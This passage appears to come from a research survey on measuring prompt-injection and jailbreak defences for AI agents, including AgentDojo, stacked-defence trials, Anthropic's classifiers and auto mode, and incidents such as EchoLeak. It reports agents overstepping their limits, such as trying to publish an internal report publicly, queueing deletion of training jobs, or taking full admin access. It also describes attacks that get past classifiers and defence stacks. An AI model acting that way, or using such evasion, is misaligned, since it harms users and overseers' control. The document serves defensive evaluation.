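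Qwen3.5-4B's low recall with step-by-step reasoning came mostly from a length limit. Delaunay allowed it 2,048 tokens per query, and on 63 of the 300 queries it reached that limit before giving a verdict. The test counted these unfinished answers as "harmless", although 59 of the 63 queries were attacks, and this reduced recall to 55%. Among the attacks for which it finished, it caught 83 of 91, or 91%.

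The detector failed open here. If the software had instead treated unfinished answers as attacks, recall would have been 95% (142 of 150) and the false positive rate 2.7% (4 of 150). A test report therefore needs to state what happens when a detector gives no answer, because that rule affected recall more than the model's classifications did in this case.

### How many harmless texts a test needs

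None of the decision models with at least 3 billion parameters flagged any of the 150 harmless queries. Their true false positive rate could still be above zero, and Delaunay gives a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 2.4%. If the true rate were 2.4%, a test of 150 harmless texts would produce no false positives about one time in 40.

In general, a detector with a false positive rate of *F* gets through *n* independent harmless texts without an error with probability (1 − *F*)ⁿ. To support a claim that the rate is below *F* with 95% confidence, a clean test needs enough texts to bring this probability down to 5%. That takes about 3/*F* texts:

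| Claimed false positive rate | Harmless texts needed, with no errors |
|---|---|
| Below 1% | about 300 |
| Below 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| Below 0.05% | about 6,000 |

The interval of 0% to 2.4% is slightly stricter because it allows a 2.5% chance of a misleading clean result instead of 5%. At the 2.5% level, the last row would require about 7,400 texts. A single false positive would also raise the requirement, from 6,000 texts to about 9,500 at the 5% level.

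A test with 150 harmless queries can't distinguish a detector that blocks 0.05% of harmless text from one that blocks 2.4%. Over an agent's harmless 20-step tasks, the first would interrupt about 1% and the second more than a third. NotInject's 339 prompts are also too few.

More texts help only if they resemble the application's traffic. PIDS-Bench's 872 public hard prompts are enough to estimate DeBERTa-v3's false positive rate on that kind of prompt fairly precisely, at between 29% and 34%, but the rates for the three collections ranged from 5% to 37%. Testing on six thousand variations of one newsletter would mostly show how the detector handles that newsletter. A trial in detect-only mode on real traffic provides more suitable texts.

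### Attackers who respond, and harm after a miss

Recall on a fixed set of attacks is likely to overstate how well a detector will do against a persistent attacker, because the attacks in the set don't change when the detector catches them. Shire and Kim assume an attacker who gets no feedback and doesn't adapt. Delaunay warns that results on Tensor Trust can't replace continued testing by people trying to break the defence.

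These tests also count every missed attack equally, whether or not it would have worked. Suppose a set contains 100 attacks, of which only 10 would succeed against a given email assistant, and a detector catches 95. The five it misses might all fail against that assistant, or they might be half of the 10 that work, but recall is 95% in both cases. Researchers have to run the assistant itself, with its model, tools and policy checks in place, to find out whether a missed message would lead it to forward private files.

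## Whole-system tests: attackers who adapt and defences combined

Researchers test a whole application by giving it an ordinary job, planting an attack in something it will read, and checking what it did. This measures both how often attacks succeed and how much ordinary work the application still completes with its defences on.

### User tasks, planted instructions and two scores

Many later tests follow the design of *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates an office suite, a messaging service, a travel agency and a bank with invented data. Each test case pairs a user task, such as counting the day's appointments, with an injection task (the attacker's goal), such as sending a security code to an outside address. The software inserts the attack text in a place that an outsider could realistically control, such as the body of an email, and that the agent has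 to read to finish the user's task.

The test cases pair each user task with every attacker goal in the same setting. The office suite has 40 user tasks and 6 attacker goals (240 cases), messaging has 21 and 5 (105), travel has 20 and 7 (140), and banking has 16 and 9 (144), for a total of 629 cases.

After each run, ordinary code compares the simulated mailbox, calendar or account with its state before the run. One function decides whether the agent completed the user's task, and another decides whether it reached the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the grader, because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the grader too. They report the attack success rate and two measures of useful work:

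- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task correctly despite the attack, with no harmful side effects.

An assistant that refused all work would have an attack success rate of 0%, so that rate means little without the other two figures. In early tests with GPT-4o, a detector from ProtectAI scanned every tool output and stopped the agent whenever it found something suspicious. Attack success fell to about 8%, but false positives stopped so many legitimate tasks that utility dropped sharply. A simple tool filter, which made the model choose its tools before it read any outside text, reduced attack success to 7.5%. In the email example, a request for a summary needs only the tool that reads mail, so the filter would remove the tool that sends it. The filter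 can't help when the user's task needs the same tools as the attack, as it did in 17% of the cases.

A low attack success rate can also reflect an agent's inability to carry out the attack. Weaker models often failed to finish the attacker's task even after they began following the injected instructions. One attacker goal in AgentDojo's travel setting had two parts, booking an expensive hotel and emailing out the user's personal details. GPT-4o never completed both, though it often completed one. AgentDojo counts that as a failed attack, even though either part alone could harm the user.

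Researchers still use the template. *StepGuard* (2026) places a guard model in front of AgentDojo's tools and measures both attack success and task completion. It also uses AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer tasks and outside material that contains helpful instructions. A detector that treats every instruction in a fetched document as an attack would make the agent fail some of those tasks.

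### DefenseComposer: thirteen defences in one harness

Researchers have mostly tested defences one at a time, although operators commonly run several at once. In *Defense Composer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) put 13 published runtime defences into a single test program, where they could switch each one on or off and change the order. Nine mark, rewrite or filter the text going into the model. One restricts the available tools, one checks each proposed tool call, and two clean the text that tools return.

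The 13 defences can form 19,045 ordered stacks of one to four, far too many to test. Chen and colleagues chose five stacks of four that together included all 13 defences, then added every smaller stack that could be made by removing defences without reordering the rest. This gave 15 stacks for each of the original five, or 75 in total. Removing ten duplicates left 65, and an agent with no defence made 66 setups. Each setup went through 40 ordinary runs and 240 attacked runs on AgentDojo, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model and the same attack texts throughout.

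| Setup | Ordinary tasks completed | User tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80.0% | 63.8% | 13.3% |
| Boundary markers and tool filter | 77.5% | 75.0% | 0.4% |
| Tool-call check and text cleaner | 50.0% | 46.3% | 0.0% |
| Four defences | 5.0% | 7.1% | 0.0% |

The four-defence stack marks untrusted text, neutralises suspicious passages, checks tool calls and removes wording that resembles a command. It stopped every attack but completed only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks. The pair in the second row stopped nearly as many attacks, kept almost all the useful work and used 40% fewer tokens than the undefended agent. The pair in the third row averaged more than 15 minutes per ordinary task, compared with 15 seconds for the undefended agent.

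Three of the researchers compared each of the four-defence stack's 38 failures with runs of the same task on smaller stacks. Only 6 matched a failure that one defence caused by itself. In 18, the defences' restrictions were harmless separately but blocked the task together, and in 12, one defence altered or removed something that a later one needed. The other 2 were unclear.

### How one defence breaks the next

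The damage usually occurs where one defence hands text to another, as several of the traced cases show:

- A user asks the assistant to post an exact sentence to the busiest channel. A defence that paraphrases text, to disrupt any hidden instructions, rewrites the user's request as well, and the assistant posts the paraphrase.
- The assistant works out which channel is the busiest by reading the membership lists. The tool-call check never receives those lists, can't see why the assistant chose that channel, and blocks the message.
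- A defence that marks untrusted text adds its marks to a file's identification number. The assistant passes the altered number to the file tool, which reports that no such file exists.
- Marks added to a short document title make it long enough for a text cleaner to examine. The cleaner takes the title for an instruction and deletes half of it. With the order reversed, the cleaner ignores the title and the task succeeds.

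Each defence did what its designers intended. A buyer who tested them separately would have found nothing wrong.

Some of this can be repaired. When Chen and colleagues changed the four-defence stack to preserve information about where cleaned text had come from, it completed 35% of ordinary tasks instead of 5%, and all the fixed attacks still failed. They also turned their repairs and measurements into 11 rules, such as keeping the user's original request available wherever a decision depends on it. They then had an AI coding agent use the rules to repair six two-defence stacks that hadn't been used to develop them. Completion of ordinary tasks rose from 66.7% to 100%, compared with 85.4% when the agent had only the defences' source code. The 100% is encouraging but imprecise, because each stack was tested on only eight ordinary tasks.

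### Attacks written for the whole stack

The earlier attacks were fixed texts, identical for every setup. Chen and colleagues next wrote attacks for three complete stacks, knowing which defences each contained and in what order. They ran 100 attacks against each stack and replayed the same attacks against an agent with no defence.

| Stack | Fixed attacks | Tailored attacks | Tailored attacks with the defences removed |
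|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary markers and tool filter | 0.4% | 8.0% | 18.0% |
| Tool-call check and text cleaner | 0.0% | 11.0% | 44.0% |
| Four defences | 0.0% | 8.0% | 14.0% |

The four-defence stack lost nearly all its usefulness and was no safer than the markers and filter together. In the replays, the defences still stopped some attacks, most clearly in the second row, where they cut successes by three quarters. The difference in the last row, six runs in a hundred, may be chance. Each stack faced its own set of attacks, so the gap between 8% and 11% can't be used to rank them. A result of 8 in 100 is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 15%.

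An automated search, which could revise its attack up to five times per task, also reached the attacker's goal once against each stack. This shows that each stack could be bypassed, but the search covered only eight to ten tasks per stack, too few to estimate reliably how often a bypass exists.

The choice of model mattered as much as the choice of stack. The fixed attacks succeeded against an undefended agent in 12.5% of runs on Alibaba's Qwen-Max and 0.8% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A defence tested only on Qwen-Max could therefore have shown a much larger drop in successful attacks than one tested only on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

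Tailored attacks also succeed more often than fixed ones against defences outside these stacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) overcame 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for most of them.

### Anthropic's browser agent, 2025 to 2026

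Anthropic has published attack success rates for its browser agent since the first pilot, the longest public record for a single commercial product line in the evidence reviewed here. The agent reads web pages and acts on them through the user's logins, and any page or email it opens may carry an injection.

| Figures for | Test | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, August 2025 | 123 cases covering 29 scenarios | 23.6% | 11.2% |
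| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same 129 scenarios | 3.7% | 0% |

The first row comes from Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* and covers a mode in which the agent acted without asking the user. The safeguards at the time included better standing instructions and a ban on some risky categories of site. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic added improved classifiers that scan untrusted content, but still called prompt injection "far from a solved problem". The system card for Opus 4.8, a document published with the model, describes probes that read the model's internal activity. The Opus 5 row adds a second layer, a classifier that blocks dangerous outgoing tool calls. According to that model's system card, its "auto mode" combines this classifier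 with the probes, which examine incoming tool results.

Not every recent model has reached zero. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reported an attack success rate of 0.3% for Claude Fable 5 with both layers running, and described the successful attacks as low in severity.

Fable 5.1 followed in September. According to Anthropic's system card, attackers had a 1.0% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, which covers programming, tool use and control of a computer's screen. Their chance was 4.8% against Opus 5 and 9.2% against the best model from another company. In a separate programming test, where an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, 9.26% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 without probes and 2.05% with them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*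 (2026) announced a successor on 9 November, so these figures are one version old.

### Why the browser figures are not one scale

The figures in the last column of the table fall from 11.2% to zero in about a year. Those in the column before it fall from 23.6% to 8.0%, rise to 31.5%, then fall to 3.7%. Neither column measures a steady change in the product, because Anthropic changed the test along the way.

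The tests differed most in their attackers. The pilot used a set of prepared cases, while the Opus 4.5 test used software that tried and combined known techniques. Once newer models had brought the success rate on that test close to zero, Anthropic had professional testers find stronger attacks in more complex websites. The number of attempts per scenario fell from 100 to 10 between the second and third rows. According to the Opus 4.5 system card, the rate in that model's test covered only attacks the model encountered, and another language model judged whether each had worked, with some false positives. The later test uses program code to judge success, and its scenarios were chosen so that the model always sees the attack.

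Several models have results on both tests, and those for Opus 4.5 show most clearly how much harder the newer test is. With the safeguards of November 2025, the model's attack success rate was 1.4% on the older test. On the newer one, with the best safeguards available that month, it was 16.7%. Anthropic also switched on extended reasoning for the second measurement, so the conditions weren't identical, but the newer attacks probably account for most of the twelvefold difference. The safeguards lowered the success rate of those attacks only slightly, from 17.6% to 16.7%.

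Comparisons within the newer test are more reliable. Without safeguards, 3.7% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5, compared with 31.5% against Opus 4.8, which is a real improvement in the model itself. This isn't a general trend, since the rates for two other models of the same generation, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5, were 0.93% and 29.7%. The second layer also seems to help. With Opus 4.8, attacks succeeded in 5 of the 129 scenarios under the earlier safeguards and in 1 under auto mode.

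Attackers succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 31.5% of attempts, but with ten attempts at each scenario, they succeeded at least once in 62.8% of scenarios.

Although no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, an attacker might still be able to break as many as 2.3% of similar scenarios, by the same rule that applies to false positives in a small test. The more serious limitation is that the testers developed their attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and Anthropic replayed them against its successors. Nobody in this test adapted attacks to Opus 5 with auto mode switched on, so the result is closer to DefenseComposer's fixed-attack column, where two of the three stacks also scored zero, than to its tailored-attack column.

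The browser tables also omit the share of ordinary tasks completed with the safeguards running, which is the figure that showed the problem with the four-defence stack. Anthropic says that Opus 4.8 balances robustness and false positives better than its predecessor, but readers can't check this from the tables.

### Is detection a losing race?

Observers have drawn opposite conclusions from these results. Willison (2025) called the pilot's 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such an agent would be a good idea without completely reliable protection. A year later, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* suggested that the zero might mean the problem was solved, but noted that OpenAI had conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

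The argument against detection is that the attacker moves second. After a defender publishes or deploys a filter, an attacker can study it and needs to find only one text that passes. A filter's good score on past attacks therefore predicts little about how it will do against new ones, as the retired browser test illustrates. Nasr and colleagues take the standard position in security research that a defence should hold against someone who knows how it works and has ample computing power. They say they did not set out to study how hard each defence was to break.

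That last choice also allows the other reading, which is about how difficult an attack becomes. Anthropic argues that its tests deliberately favour the attacker. Real attackers usually don't know the exact deployment they are targeting, and each failed attempt makes them more likely to be noticed. On this view, a defence that lets through 2% of attempts instead of 9% is worth having even though it isn't strictly secure.

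How much it is worth depends on what happens after a failure. Let *s* be the chance that one attempt succeeds and *c* the chance that a failed attempt gets the attacker shut out. If the attacker keeps trying until one or the other happens, and every attempt has the same chances,

probability of eventual success = *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*c*).

In the programming results for Fable 5.1, *s* was 9.26% without probes and 2.05% with them. If *c* were 5%, the attacker would eventually succeed 67% of the time without probes and 30% of the time with them. If failures had no consequences, *c* would be zero and the attacker would always succeed eventually. The probes would then only raise the average number of attempts needed from about 11 to about 49. In the real test, the chances of success were far from equal across scenarios, and with probes on, no attempt succeeded in 22 of the 40.

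So if nobody follows up a detector's alerts, blocking alone does little to stop a patient attacker. Attackers may also be able to rehearse, because anyone can subscribe to a commercial browser agent and test attacks on their own account, where the intended victim sees none of the failures. Anthropic's point about unknown deployments therefore applies more strongly to a company's private assistant, which has its own tools and rules, than to a product sold to the public.

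Layering defences should help because an attack has to get past every layer. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, only 1% get through both. Anthropic says that its probes and its action classifier fail independently because the probes examine incoming data and the classifier examines outgoing actions. Examining different things makes shared failures less likely but not impossible, and an attacker who knows about both layers will look for a text that passes both. Chen and colleagues' tailored attacks were as successful against four defences as against two.

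The benefit of safeguards also varies with the setting. When Opus 4.8 controlled a computer's screen directly, probes reduced the share of successful attempts only from 7.14% to 5.11%, and an attacker allowed 200 attempts per scenario still succeeded in about half of the 14 scenarios. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, cites these results as a reason to doubt that safeguards added at deployment make up for a less robust model. Against Opus 5, which is more robust to begin with, attacks succeeded in only one of the 14 scenarios.

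Safeguards can also work against each other in production, much as in DefenseComposer. Fable 5.1's classifiers for dangerous requests about cyberattacks and biology can hand a conversation over to the older Opus 4.8, and this happened in about half of the programming runs on Gray Swan's benchmark. The handovers did no harm there, because the older model resisted injection equally well on that benchmark. But Opus 5's attack success rate in the 200-attempt programming test rose from 0.56% in one system card to 2.68% in a later one. The later card was the first to include such handovers, which may partly explain the increase.

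On balance, the evidence supports the second reading, within limits. Models and layered safeguards have made injection several times harder in programming, and the improvement against known browser attacks is much larger. However, no published test shows a detector withstanding a well-resourced attacker who adapts to the complete system. A detector is therefore a reasonable main defence for the email assistant against a misleading summary or an unwanted calendar entry, but not against an attack that forwards private files.

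If an attacker sent one email to 100,000 assistants, and the 0.08% success rate measured against Opus 4.8 in auto mode held, about 80 users would lose files. But the mailing would also produce tens of thousands of failed attempts, many of them flagged. If the company running the assistants recorded these failures and had someone read the record, it could recognise the pattern and block the message for everyone who hadn't yet opened it.

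## Deployed systems: production figures and incident reports

Live traffic contains ordinary requests and attacks in their natural proportions, which test sets rarely do, but it is unlabelled. Operators can count and review the requests a defence blocked, but not the attacks that nobody noticed. Most production figures therefore describe blocked requests and overhead, and operators choose which figures to publish.

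### Constitutional Classifiers++: one query in 2,000 refused

Anthropic published *Constitutional Classifiers++* in January 2026. It describes a defence against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a cascade. A probe reads the model's activations during every exchange, and if its score passes a threshold, software sends the exchange to a second classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. The second classifier doesn't replace the probe's verdict. The system combines the two:

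final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Suppose the system refuses any exchange with a final score above 0. If the probe gives +4 and the classifier gives −6, the final score is −0.5 and the user gets the answer. If the classifier gives −4 instead, the final score is +0.4 and the system refuses. Anthropic's team combined the two because the probe's and classifier's scores on jailbreak attempts agreed less than two separate classifiers' scores did, so one can often correct the other.

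From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system in a shadow deployment, which scored production traffic without affecting what users received. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

Anthropic's post about the work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. At most 500 in a million queries were therefore wrongly refused, but precision can't be calculated from this figure alone. If 100 of the million queries were jailbreaks and the system caught them all, 400 of the 500 refusals would be mistakes, and if only 10 were jailbreaks, 490 would be. Recall on live traffic is also unknown.

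The system is the last of four that Anthropic compared:

| System | Added computing (oldest system = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found by testers | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
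| Cascade starting with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The figures for added computing are relative to the oldest system in the table, so the 3.5 doesn't mean that the defence adds 3.5% to the computing needed to run Claude. Anthropic puts the actual increase at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first version it published, in 2025. The probe adds almost no computing, and the more compute-intensive classifier runs on only about one exchange in 18.

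The final system improves less on refusal rate than on cost. Anthropic mainly compares it with that first version, which had a refusal rate of 0.38%, but two of the intermediate systems refused fewer queries than the final one. The differences among these three are small enough that changes in traffic could explain them.

### What the testers' score measures

Anthropic can't tell from live traffic how many jailbreaks get through, so it paid people to look for them. Testers received eight questions about weapons and tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most of the questions. The largest reward was $35,000. A language model graded each answer against a checklist based on answers from an unprotected model. An answer counted as a success if it met at least half as many criteria as the unprotected model's answer. Anthropic called an attack a high-risk vulnerability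 if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions, then calculated the number of these vulnerabilities per query sent by testers.

Testers spent about 1,700 hours testing the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, a rate of 0.005 per thousand queries. The tester who found it needed 30 hours. No attack succeeded on all eight questions.

One success is too few to estimate the rate precisely. A system with a true rate of 0.028 per thousand queries could plausibly produce only one success in 198,000, and that rate is higher than the 0.019 measured for the oldest system. The rate also depends on how testers work, since it falls if they send more queries that have no chance of succeeding. The result for the two-classifier cascade is another reason for caution. Testers in the reward programme found no jailbreak that worked on all its questions, but experts outside the programme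 found one with considerable effort and automated tools.

Finding a jailbreak that worked took a motivated person days, which would deter many people but not a determined group. Anthropic's team also learned that ordinary software bugs around a classifier can let jailbreaks through, so tests need to cover the whole deployed system.

### Claude Code's auto mode: a classifier in place of the user

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can run commands on a user's computer. It originally asked for approval before most of them. In auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks them instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how a tool call is handled:

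1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run without a check. So do commands that the user has specifically allowed, unless the permission is broad enough to let the agent run any code.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because the user can review and reverse them.
3. A language model judges everything else, including web requests and system commands. It first gives a one-word verdict, under instructions to block if in doubt. If that verdict is "block", it looks at the call again and reasons step by step before deciding.

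The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. An injected instruction in a web page therefore can't reach it directly, and the agent's explanations can't influence its decision. If the email assistant worked this way, the classifier would never read the stranger's message. It would see a request for a summary followed by an attempt to send private files to an outside address, which is enough to recognise the problem. The drawback is that the classifier can't check where the agent got a detail. If the agent cancels a job by number, the classifier can't tell whether the number came from a search result or the agent made it up.

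A separate probe scans tool results for injections. It doesn't block them, but adds a warning to the text that the agent reads.

When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the software hands control back to the user. A false positive therefore usually leads to one retry instead of ending the task.

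Anthropic measured the classifier's errors on three sets of tool calls:

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data thefts missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First verdict only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second step removes about 95% of the false positives, but also approves some dangerous actions that the first would have blocked. Overeager actions are meant to help but go beyond what the user authorised, such as deleting shared files after a request to tidy up. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly determined that the user had agreed to it.

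The 17% is based on 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest to recognise.

### Auto mode compared with human approval

Most users don't review permission requests carefully, so a system with a 17% miss rate can do better than they do, though it compares poorly with a careful reviewer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, and describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a programming session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands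 (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users and may have paid less attention. The gap is still large enough that it probably reflects a real advantage over routinely clicking to approve actions. The comparison doesn't show that auto mode is better than a specialist who reviews a few high-risk actions, and Anthropic still recommends human review for major changes to production systems.

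The evidence from real sessions is weaker. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either mode causes harm. Users also chose their own mode, and may have chosen differently for different kinds of work.

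At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included at least one block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that auto mode is useful. False positives alone could produce a figure that high. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checked calls has about a 10% chance of a wrongful block even if the agent does nothing dangerous. Someone would have to review the blocked calls to find out how many were justified.

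Anthropic also commissioned two adversarial tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety evaluator, inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming sessions. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterward. Part of the test used attacks Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement wasn't limited to known examples. In the other test, by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode or other added safeguards, so the result mostly reflects the models' own resistance. As in Anthropic's browser tests, the testers had developed the attacks against an older model.

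Auto mode blocked these three agent actions inside Anthropic. In one, after an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public site. In another, an agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 computing units and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. In the third, an agent setting up read-only access to billing data chose a role with full administrative control. None of these cases involved an attacker, so a detector that looks only for injections would have missed them.

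Willison (2026) writes in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that in August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that got past Claude Code's auto mode.

### Injections on the public web

How useful these defences are depends partly on how often agents encounter injections. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive of the public web for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They then reviewed the matches, judging similar ones in groups. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000, across 285 of 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites).

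The search matched 20,350 pages, of which 10,674 contained no injection. Many of the false matches were tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection. Injections were so rare in this real collection of text that more than half of the matches were false alarms, even though the false positive rate was less than one page in 100,000, far lower than that of any detector in the tests described earlier. At the same level of rarity, a detector with perfect recall and a false positive rate of 0.05% would be correct in fewer than 2% of its alarms.

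Most of the injections came from the people who ran the sites. Site operators placed 80.6% of them. Another 17.6% were in material that others had supplied for publication, such as job advertisements, and 1.8% were in comments and other user posts. Copying was common. Across a larger collection of 15,387 injections, which added cases from two search services for internet-connected servers, 54 templates accounted for 95%. Khodayari and colleagues sorted this larger collection by purpose, counting some injections under more than one:

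| Purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted material from reuse | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Exposing automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replacing the system's task, with no clear further aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extracting secrets or the system's instructions | 13 | 10 |

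Many of the people who wrote these injections are trying to keep AI systems away from their material and probably don't consider themselves attackers. An agent that followed the injections could still fail at its user's task. About 70% of the injections were invisible to people because they were in parts of a page that browsers never display. The injections also tended to stay in place. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then.

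Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections by asking 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, with each page supplied in four formats. Models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of runs when the page was plain text, and in 0.2% to 1.1% with the other formats. Small models followed it most often, in 8% of plain-text runs. Some of the lower rates are misleading because two of the formats produced texts too long for some models to process. In six runs, a model recognised the injection and followed it anyway. The models had no tools, so the test didn't measure whether an injection could make an agent send or delete anything.

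One page in 124,000 is a minimum. The search could miss injections in other languages or in unfamiliar wording, and the archive contains few pages that require a login. A site can also show an injection only to AI agents and serve the archive a clean page. The number may also be growing. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025.

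Someone who wants one company's files has little reason to post instructions on a public page when they can email an employee, so the rarity of attempts to steal data should not reassure the operator of an email assistant. Some evidence about email attacks comes from a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an assistant running on OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6 and try to make it reveal a secret. About 6,000 attempts failed, according to a page of Willison's blog, *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*. Willison found this encouraging but warned that a more sophisticated attacker might still succeed.

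### EchoLeak: a deployed classifier that missed

Incident reports can show in detail how a defence failed, but not how often defences fail. An incident becomes public only if someone notices it, reports it and is free to publish. The reports also over-represent well-known products, because more researchers examine them.

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract data without the user clicking anything. A single email from an outsider could make Copilot disclose internal data, according to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025). Aim Security told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished its patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Aim published the details on 11 June. The entry *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10.

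Microsoft already had a classifier to detect indirect injection. Reddy and Gujral report that researchers evaded it and then bypassed each further protection, so no layer detected or blocked the attack.

What Copilot recorded is harder to determine. Microsoft reported that nobody had used the flaw in real attacks, but outsiders can't check this without access to its records. The classifier's verdicts alone wouldn't support the claim, since the classifier missed this attack. Once Aim had explained the attack, Microsoft could have searched for earlier victims, but only with records of the retrieved emails, the text sent to the model and the outgoing requests.

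The patch closed these particular routes. Aim's own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), warned that the same technique might work on other assistants that retrieve documents. Further flaws in Copilot followed, though not necessarily of the same kind. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* describes one that could disclose information, which the company says it has fully fixed. In July 2026, the researcher Håkon Måløy described a way for hidden instructions to spread between documents through Copilot for Word. Willison notes that Microsoft had 144 days to respond before publication, but that no available measure covered the whole class of attack.

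### A theft that looks like authorised work

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes several of the company's own failures. One involved Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that runs its code inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the user's real one. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could make the agent send other files to an attacker's account. The files went to a service on the agent's list of permitted destinations, so the check on outgoing traffic let them through.

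That check worked as designed, but the rule was too broad. It restricted where data could go but not whose account could receive them. Anthropic added a check that accepts only requests carrying the credentials of the user's own session.

The attack would also have been difficult to detect afterwards. Anthropic explains that when an injected tool result leads an agent to send data out, "the log just shows a successful, authorized API call". Nothing would look wrong in a log of only the tool, the destination and the result, but an investigator would have leads if the log also recorded which account received the files and what the agent had read beforehand.

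The virtual machine created a second problem with records because the security software that companies install on their computers couldn't see inside it. Administrators can retrieve event logs later, but Anthropic acknowledges that this doesn't replace live monitoring. An operator who isolates an agent to limit the damage it can do may therefore have to build a separate way to observe it.

User instructions can defeat detection too. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code malicious instructions, and the agent sent out the employee's credentials in 24 of 25 repeats. The classifiers compare an agent's actions with the user's request, and these actions matched it. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic could reliably stop such an attack.

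### The Copilot audit-log gap

In these cases, the log might at least have contained the relevant events. In August 2025, however, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio reported that Microsoft 365 Copilot could sometimes summarise a file without recording in the customer's audit log that it had accessed the file. This required no attack on the model, and the user could be authorised to open the file, so there was no injection to detect and no forbidden action to block.

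The gap matters most when an organisation suspects one of its own staff. If an employee used Copilot to read confidential files before leaving for a competitor, an investigator might search the log and conclude that nobody had opened them. A tamper-evident log would not have helped, because nobody had altered an entry.

Microsoft fixed the fault in August, about six weeks after Korman reported it. According to Korman, the company didn't plan to notify customers because they had nothing to install. Customers still had reason to know, because the fix didn't restore the missing entries, and anyone relying on logs from earlier months has to consider that they may omit some file access.

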